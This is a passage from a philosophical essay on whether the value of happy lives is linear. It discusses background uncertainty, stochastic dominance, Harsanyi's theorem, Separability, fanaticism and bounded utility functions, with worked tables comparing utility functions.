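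A causal decision theorist can't ignore shared outcomes either. If all the other worlds are already betting on the same digit of pi, they will have 11 billion lives each if the bet succeeds and only 1 billion each if it fails. Her own gamble would add lives only when the other worlds already have many, so with logarithmic utility the sure option is worth 4.8 times as much to her. If all the others had taken the sure option, she should gamble.

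The best arrangement is for about 21% of the worlds to gamble and the rest to take the sure option, which gives an expected gain of 1.630 instead of 1.609. Agents who all reason alike could do this by using a quantum random number to decide whether to bet on the digit. This would spread a logical risk across branches, as an investor spreads money across companies. But the branches may already differ, since quantum noise probably affects which people are born.

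### Bets on a large universe

The size of the background is uncertain, and this uncertainty is also outside u. For example, if the Everett interpretation is false, it is false everywhere. Finnveden pointed out that far fewer people exist under some logical hypotheses, so a person with diminishing returns shouldn't always care most about the worlds where she can affect the most people.

For a small change n, each hypothesis about N contributes approximately its probability times n·u′(N) to her expected utility. Returns to lives can be nearly linear under every hypothesis while a life still counts for more in a small universe than in a large one. In the table, she considers two equally likely universes, with backgrounds of 10¹² and 10¹⁸ happy lives. The last column shows how many lives she must gain in the large universe to make up for losing one in the small universe.

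| Returns | Value of 1 million more lives if N = 10¹² | Value of 1 billion more lives if N = 10¹⁸ | Lives needed to offset one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic | 1 millionth | 1 billionth | 1 million |

Suppose one project saves a million lives if the universe is small, and another saves a billion if it is large. A person with linear returns chooses the second. A person with square-root returns is indifferent, and a person with logarithmic returns chooses the first unless the large universe is more than a thousand times as probable. Hubinger's conclusion therefore doesn't extend to bets on the universe being large, because people with different utility functions can still disagree about which universe to plan for. By his argument, they agree when an option adds the same numbers of lives with the same chances in every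 universe they consider, provided each universe is large enough.

Correlated choices complicate such bets. If agents like her make up the same share of every universe, a large universe contains proportionally more of them, so she can change the total by proportionally more. With logarithmic utility, the universe's size doesn't matter, because only the ratio of n to N does, and she weights each hypothesis by its probability. With linear returns, the large universe counts a million times as much in this example.

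### When uncertainty makes one option dominant

Uncertainty about the background can also favour risk neutrality. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives a counterpart, for moral value, to Mu and colleagues' theorem about wealth. He notes that the standard axioms allow any increasing utility function, so they don't require a person who cares only about saving lives to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten. He argues that stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value, can often supply this requirement.

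On their own, neither the sure 4 billion lives nor the gamble dominates. The sure option has a better chance of adding at least 1 billion, and the gamble has a better chance of adding at least 5 billion. But suppose she is unsure about the value of everything else in the world, measured in happy lives, with suffering counted as negative so that the value has no lower limit. If the probabilities fall off exponentially on both sides of her best guess, the gamble dominates once the standard deviation exceeds about 17 billion lives, meaning that it gives her a better chance of exceeding any given total.

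Even exponential saturation with k = 5 billion gives her no reason to refuse. She still prefers the sure option given each possible background. But this background can be so bad that both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so her utility function can't rank them.

How much uncertainty is needed depends on how quickly the probabilities of extreme values fall. Mu and colleagues needed only $200 of uncertainty for their $10 coin flip because they assumed exponential tails. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) uses a background that is 99% normal distribution. With a standard deviation of $3,525, this background makes a coin flip between losing $10 and gaining $12 dominant. A purely normal background would never be enough, because its lower tail thins out so fast that, far enough down, the possible loss raises the chance of ending below a given level by more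 than the possible gain lowers it. The other 1% of the distribution therefore has to provide a thicker tail.

Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world can't avoid this kind of uncertainty. That seems plausible for stakes of a few billion lives, since estimates of the number of lives that exist differ by many powers of ten. But the background must be independent of the gamble, so dominance may not hold if many other worlds are betting on the same digit of pi. Tarsney's result also doesn't require anyone to accept tiny chances of vast prizes.

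### Infinitely many lives

Hubinger set infinite totals aside, and Tarsney and Thomas considered only finite worlds. If infinitely many happy lives exist, adding ten billion doesn't increase the total, so u has no slope at N to multiply by n. Yet Wilkinson notes that several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe with infinitely many agents almost identical to us.

He uses a principle called Expansionism to compare such worlds. We choose any point in space and time, add up the differences in value between two outcomes within some distance of it, and increase the distance. One outcome is better if it eventually stays ahead no matter which point we start from. Ten billion extra lives here are therefore an improvement, because any large enough region contains all of them.

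Expansionism ranks outcomes but not gambles, so it doesn't require a lone person to be risk-neutral. If her choice affects only her own world, she could still apply a square root to the difference she makes. But suppose infinitely many agents choose as she does and each flips a separate coin. The gamble adds an average of 1 billion more lives per world than the sure option, so with probability 1 its total eventually becomes and remains higher as the region grows. Any theory on which a certainly better outcome is preferable therefore implies that they should take the gamble, however the theory treats risk. If the sure option were instead 5 billion lives, the gamble's average, the option with the higher total would keep changing as the region grew, and Expansionism would rank neither outcome above the other.

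There is no such guarantee when the outcomes depend on a shared coin. The gamble is infinitely better than the sure option if the coin lands heads and infinitely worse if it lands tails, so expansionism can't determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

It also conflicts with fungibility, since it depends on where lives are. Moving infinitely many happy lives closer together can count as an improvement even if every person's life is as good as before. Another repair is to give lives weights that add up to a finite number, as UDASSA does. Hubinger's argument then works as before if a person applies a smooth function to the total weight and her choice affects only a tiny share of that weight. But if the worlds that share a logical risk together hold a large part of the weight, diminishing returns can still make her cautious.

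A person may also be unsure whether the universe is infinite. Wilkinson argues that a moderate chance of infinitely many similar agents is enough for risk neutrality, because an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. Someone whose utility has an upper limit can deny this. Wilkinson replies that such a person would have to make bizarre choices elsewhere if the chance is as high as a tenth or a half.

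## Is there a case for linear value that does not need a large universe?

Hubinger's argument depends on there being a vast number of other happy lives. Two other arguments would make returns linear even if no lives existed beyond those at stake. One is a theorem about what is good for each person, and the other starts from the premise that distant lives don't affect the value of a new life.

### Ann, Ben and a coin

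Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. For each person, a utility function measures how good each gamble is for them. Another utility function measures how good each gamble is overall. If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. Given these premises, and provided that each person could do well while the others do badly, overall value must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

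Two people are enough to see why. Suppose Ann and Ben are ill, and each has a utility of 1 if they recover and 0 if they don't. Overall value is 0 if neither recovers, a if only Ann does, b if only Ben does, and s if both do. A coin decides between the outcomes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Only Ann recovers | Only Ben recovers |
| Second gamble | Both recover | Neither recovers |

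Ann and Ben each have an even chance of recovery under both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and, by the third premise, equally good overall. Their expected overall values are ½a + ½b and ½s, so s = a + b. Ben's recovery adds b whether or not Ann recovers. The same reasoning covers partial recoveries. An outcome that gives Ann a utility of ½ and Ben 0 is as good for each of them as a coin flip between "only Ann" and "neither", so its overall value is ½a.

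Someone can resist this argument by rejecting the third premise. An egalitarian may prefer the second gamble because it never leaves Ann well and Ben ill, or the reverse, while a person who dreads losing both will prefer the first. Harsanyi's premise rules out both preferences, since neither Ann nor Ben has a stake in whether their outcomes match.

In this version of the theorem, every outcome contains the same people, so it implies nothing about the value of adding more. Three ways to value a population of n people are total welfare, average welfare, and average welfare times √n. These multiply the sum of everyone's welfare by 1, 1/n and 1/√n respectively. When n is fixed, the multipliers are constants, so all three methods rank every gamble the same way. But if everyone has a welfare of 1, going from four people to nine raises the first value from 4 to 9, leaves the second at 1, and raises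 the third from 2 to 3. Harsanyi's premises are therefore compatible with linear returns to additional happy lives, square-root returns, or none.

*A fungibility theorem*, an online post, has a similar gap. It concerns one person who wants to raise the expected amount of several things, such as her family's welfare and everyone's total welfare. If no change to her plan for life would raise one of these expected amounts without lowering another, the plan maximises some weighted sum of them. This makes her values exchangeable at fixed rates, but it gives her no reason to count happy lives linearly, because one of the things she wants to raise could be the square root of their number instead of the number itself.

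### Chances for people who may never exist

To cover changes in population, we can apply Harsanyi's premises to a fixed pool of possible people and treat never existing as one of the things that can happen to them. Replace "recovers" in the table with "lives a happy life", and "doesn't recover" with "never exists". Each gamble gives Ann and Ben an even chance of a happy life, so the two are equally good. If it doesn't matter which of them exists, one life for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between two lives and none:

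u(1) = ½u(0) + ½u(2)

Larger pools of possible people give the same equation for larger numbers, and only a linear value function satisfies all the equations. For example, suppose the pool is 10 billion possible people, and the choice is between 4 billion happy lives for certain and a 50% chance of 10 billion. If a fair lottery picks who lives under the certain option, each possible person has a 40% chance of a happy life. The gamble gives each of them a 50% chance, so it is better for everyone in the pool. Anyone who accepts the extended premises should therefore take the gamble, even in an otherwise empty universe.

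Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point to theorems that derive an unbounded utility function from impartiality between people and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall. Where we place nonexistence on the scale of individual welfare sets the critical level, but value still scales linearly.

The extension is also the weakest part of the argument. If Ann never exists, it is hard to say for whom her life would have been better. Someone who thinks existence can't be better for a person than nonexistence has no reason to accept the third premise for possible people. They can agree with Harsanyi about everyone who exists in any case and still think returns to further lives diminish.

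### Lives in ancient Egypt

Derek Parfit objected that average utilitarianism makes the decision to have a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Diminishing returns to the number of happy lives avoid this result, because one more happy life is always an improvement, but they make decisions about risk depend on ancient Egypt. A person with logarithmic returns takes the gamble on 10 billion lives only if more than 8 billion happy lives exist regardless of her choice. Suppose she knows of 7.9 billion and can't tell whether another 200 million people in ancient Egypt were happy. She should gamble if they were and take the sure 4 billion if they weren't.

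This seems absurd, and the reason supports linear value. Nothing she does can help or harm the Egyptians, and their happiness takes nothing away from anyone born later. If a happy life is good because of what it is like for the person living it, the good it adds should be the same whoever else has lived. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom makes the related point that in finite worlds an act matters morally for the absolute difference it makes, however small a part of the universe that is.

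However, a principle that covers only known backgrounds isn't enough to establish linearity. Someone whose value function saturates exponentially would never consult the archaeologist, because adding the same number of lives to every outcome never changes her ranking of gambles. The argument needs a stronger principle, which *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) calls Separability. It also covers uncertain backgrounds. If one gamble is better than another, it is still better when we add the same distant gamble to both.

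Suppose a fair coin determines whether a distant planet has one happy inhabitant (heads) or none (tails). We can choose between creating one happy person here if it lands heads and creating one if it lands tails. These options are equally good without the planet, so by Separability they are equally good with it. With the planet included, the first option gives two lives on heads and none on tails, while the second gives one life either way. An even chance of two lives or none is therefore as good as one life for certain, which is the same equation we got from the case of possible people. It rules out exponential saturation too.

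Separability can't hold without restriction, though, if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Russell's proof uses a lottery W, which tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either, so by Separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin can link X and Y to W. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number, and if it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right odds, but together they always create exactly twice W's number, which is what two copies of W create. Separability therefore implies that one pair is better than the other even though both always create the same number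 of lives, which is a contradiction if only that number matters.

Defenders of Separability can limit it to gambles with finitely many results, and the coin argument for linearity still works under that limit. But a principle that leads to contradiction in one setting is less secure in others. Russell doesn't settle whether such restricted arguments succeed, and finds all the remaining consistent views very strange.

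### When value depends on the whole

The value of a part can depend on the whole it belongs to. A person who wants to be sure that someone exists will prefer one life for certain to a coin flip between two lives and none. She can prefer this without thinking that a neighbour on another planet makes anyone's life worse.

Alex Mennen defends this kind of answer in two online posts, the second titled *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. Mennen's target is the "Linear Utility Hypothesis", which says that the value an experience adds never depends on the state of the rest of the universe. Mennen thinks the claim that distant events can't affect what is good here restates the hypothesis in a more appealing way more than it argues for it. People already let remote facts guide them, as when they honour the wishes of dead friends. And if Alice and Bob were both in danger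 while a copy of Alice was safely on her way to another planet, Mennen would see a reason to save Bob rather than Alice.

In another of Mennen's cases, you can live n more normal years, or live the next year and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it each time. Mennen expects nearly everyone to prefer the normal years, even if next year would be better than average. This is good evidence that the value of a life isn't the sum of the values of its moments. It is weaker evidence about populations, because a person can care about how the moments of each life fit together and still count every whole life equally.

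In Mennen's main case, humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would consider it crazy.

One commenter replied that people value experiences both for their own sake and for their relations to other experiences, so utility would have a linear part plus a part that depends on those relations. Mennen answered that people can value experiences for their own sake even if each additional one adds less value, and that anyone who claims human values have such a strict structure should have to argue for it. Mennen's first point seems right, since valuing a life for its own sake doesn't settle whether the amount of value it adds depends on what else exists.

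The commenter's compromise also helps Mennen less than it appears to. Suppose the relational part is a bonus for avoiding extinction. To make the sure 10¹⁰⁰ lives preferable, the bonus would have to be worth more than 10¹⁰¹ lives, ten times the civilisation it protects. However large the fixed bonus, the linear part outweighs it once the population is large enough. The commenter tentatively accepted the gamble and suggested that people reject it because they react to the exponents, and 102 seems hardly more than 100. Mennen knew that people often neglect scale but still couldn't accept a 90% chance of destroying everything for a hundredfold gain.

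### Tiny chances of vast prizes

Mennen's gamble has a one in ten chance of success, but linear value at every scale also requires accepting gambles with almost no chance. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Maximising the expected number of lives favours the research, even if its chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people. It also implies what Wilkinson calls fanaticism: for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better.

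A series of reasonable steps can easily lead to fanaticism. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works 99.9% of the time, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and reduce the chance of working by 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be reckless (their word for fanatical) or timid, meaning that it sometimes refuses any increase in a prize to avoid a slight loss of probability, unless it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

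Caution of Buchak's kind doesn't help, because a large enough prize still outweighs a tiny probability. Someone who values lives linearly but squares the probability of winning prefers 10 billion lives for certain to a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰, but she takes the chance if the prize is above 10⁵⁰. Ignoring very small probabilities has a different problem, which is that the size of a probability depends on how finely we describe the results. An even chance of ten happy years can also be described as negligible chances of countless slightly different decades. Beckstead and Thomas consider a repair that discounts only the extremely good and extremely bad results of each gamble, but they think it leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

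Unbounded utility has stranger consequences when a gamble has infinitely many possible results. The expected number of lives created by Russell's lottery W is infinite, because each possible result adds 1 to it. So a person with linear returns prefers W to any sure number of lives. But W always produces a finite number, so she would always prefer a new ticket to the result she got. A version of W with one extra life in every case has the same infinite expectation, although it is certain to turn out better. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't resolve such cases, because it covers only gambles with finitely many results. Leonard Savage's alternative theorem also covers gambles with infinitely many results, but it always gives a bounded utility function.

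Mennen thinks the problem already arises under ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a stranger demands five dollars and claims to control the fates of n people, where n is far too large to write out. A person with linear returns should pay unless her confidence in the claim falls at least as fast as n grows. Some people propose a "leverage penalty" that would lower her confidence this quickly. Only about one person in n can control the fates of n others, so the chance that you have met such a person shrinks in proportion as n grows.

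Mennen objects that nobody really assigns probabilities that low. Any evidence has at least, say, a 1 in 10 to the power of 10²⁶ chance of being fake. So with a large enough n, someone who applied the penalty would have to dismiss the stranger's claim even after he tore open the sky. It doesn't follow that she should pay. For every hypothesis on which vast numbers of people meet fraudulent strangers, there is another with far more people and some honest strangers, and so on without end. Mennen compares the expected number of lives to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which never settles on a value. If this is right, she can't use linear returns to decide whether to pay.

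### The price of a ceiling

With a bounded utility function, expected utilities always exist and fanaticism disappears, but the result is timidity. Beckstead and Thomas start with a machine that has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. A redesign saves 10,000 lives instead, but 1% of the time when it switches on, it malfunctions and saves only 999. This is plainly an improvement. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such steps, the machine saves 10^1003 lives if it works and nobody if it malfunctions.

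Anyone with a ceiling must refuse some step if the series continues far enough. Suppose value is x/(x + k), with k = 10 billion and no background. Once the working machine saves 10²² lives, such a person refuses to multiply that number by ten because of the 1% chance of saving one life fewer.

A ceiling also makes the dependence on distant places extreme. In the table, another galaxy has a 10% chance of containing 10¹⁵ happy lives whatever we do. Option B has a 0.02% chance of creating 10¹⁵ lives here, in a case where the other galaxy is empty. Option C has a 10% chance of creating 10¹⁰⁰ lives here, but only if the other galaxy is full.

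| | Probability 10% | Probability 0.02% | Probability 89.98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| Option C | 10¹⁵ + 10¹⁰⁰ | 0 | 0 |

C is 500 times as likely to create lives and would create vastly more of them. Yet if value is x/(x + 10¹²), B is twice as good. The person can explain that B helps when there would otherwise be nobody, while C adds lives to a universe whose value is already near its upper limit. But she would rank C far above B if she learned that the other galaxy had always been empty, and it is hard to believe that the ranking depends so heavily on strangers whom neither option affects.

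A limit on how bad suffering can be is even harder to accept than a limit on how good things can be. It would mean that each additional year of agony matters less as the total grows, and Beckstead and Thomas doubt that bad years ever become less bad in this way.

Wilkinson considers fanaticism more plausible than the consequences of avoiding it. He also distrusts the intuition against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism but doesn't support fanaticism, because the same people judge the steps in the argument for it. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues that nobody can satisfy the intuition in every case, and suggests a position that is neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.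 *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats the paradox as a reason to set formal decision theory aside when values become huge.

Returns can be linear and still have a ceiling if value is proportional to weight and the weights of all the lives in the universe add up to a finite total, as they do under UDASSA. The stranger who claims to control n people is then also claiming that you have at most 1/n of the total weight. Mennen considers this the most viable form of the linear hypothesis but doubts that such weights follow from physics. If they don't, using them would mean arbitrarily preferring some places over others.

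### Straight nearby, curved further out

Harsanyi's theorem for possible people and Separability both make returns linear at every scale, so anyone who relies on either faces fanaticism. Hubinger's argument makes returns nearly linear only for changes that are small compared with the background. Mennen has some sympathy for this kind of argument but doubts that everything we can affect is such a small part of what matters. He also notes that the argument isn't meant to show that utility is linear globally.

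Suppose 10²⁵ happy lives will exist whatever a person does, and she can either add 10¹⁰ more for certain or take a 10⁻²⁰ chance of adding 10⁴⁰. The last column shows how large the prize would have to be for her to prefer the gamble.

| Utility function | Gain from the sure lives | Expected gain from the gamble | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u = x | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Square root, u = √x | 0.0016 | 1 | 2.5 × 10³⁴ |
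| Logarithm, u = log x | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10 to the power of 43,454 |
| Saturating fraction, u = x/(x + 10²⁵) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | No prize is enough |

With linear utility, the gamble is ten billion times as good as the sure lives, but with logarithmic utility the sure lives are about 2,900 times as good as the gamble. The prize is 10¹⁵ times the background, so a linear approximation to the logarithm would greatly overstate its value. Someone with logarithmic utility would still behave as if returns were linear when the payoffs are small compared with the background of 10²⁵. Given a choice between 10¹⁰ lives for certain and a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10²² lives, she would take the chance, because it is worth about a hundred times as much.

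Diminishing returns alone don't prevent fanaticism. A person with square-root utility takes the original gamble. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a person with that utility would also take the gamble if the prize were large enough. Only the last function in the table rules out fanaticism.

In a larger universe, the person with logarithmic utility also accepts some long shots she would otherwise reject. Once the background passes about 4 × 10²⁸ lives, she prefers the 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ lives to the sure ten billion. The more happy lives she believes exist elsewhere, the less the sure ten billion add to her utility, and the longer the odds she should accept.
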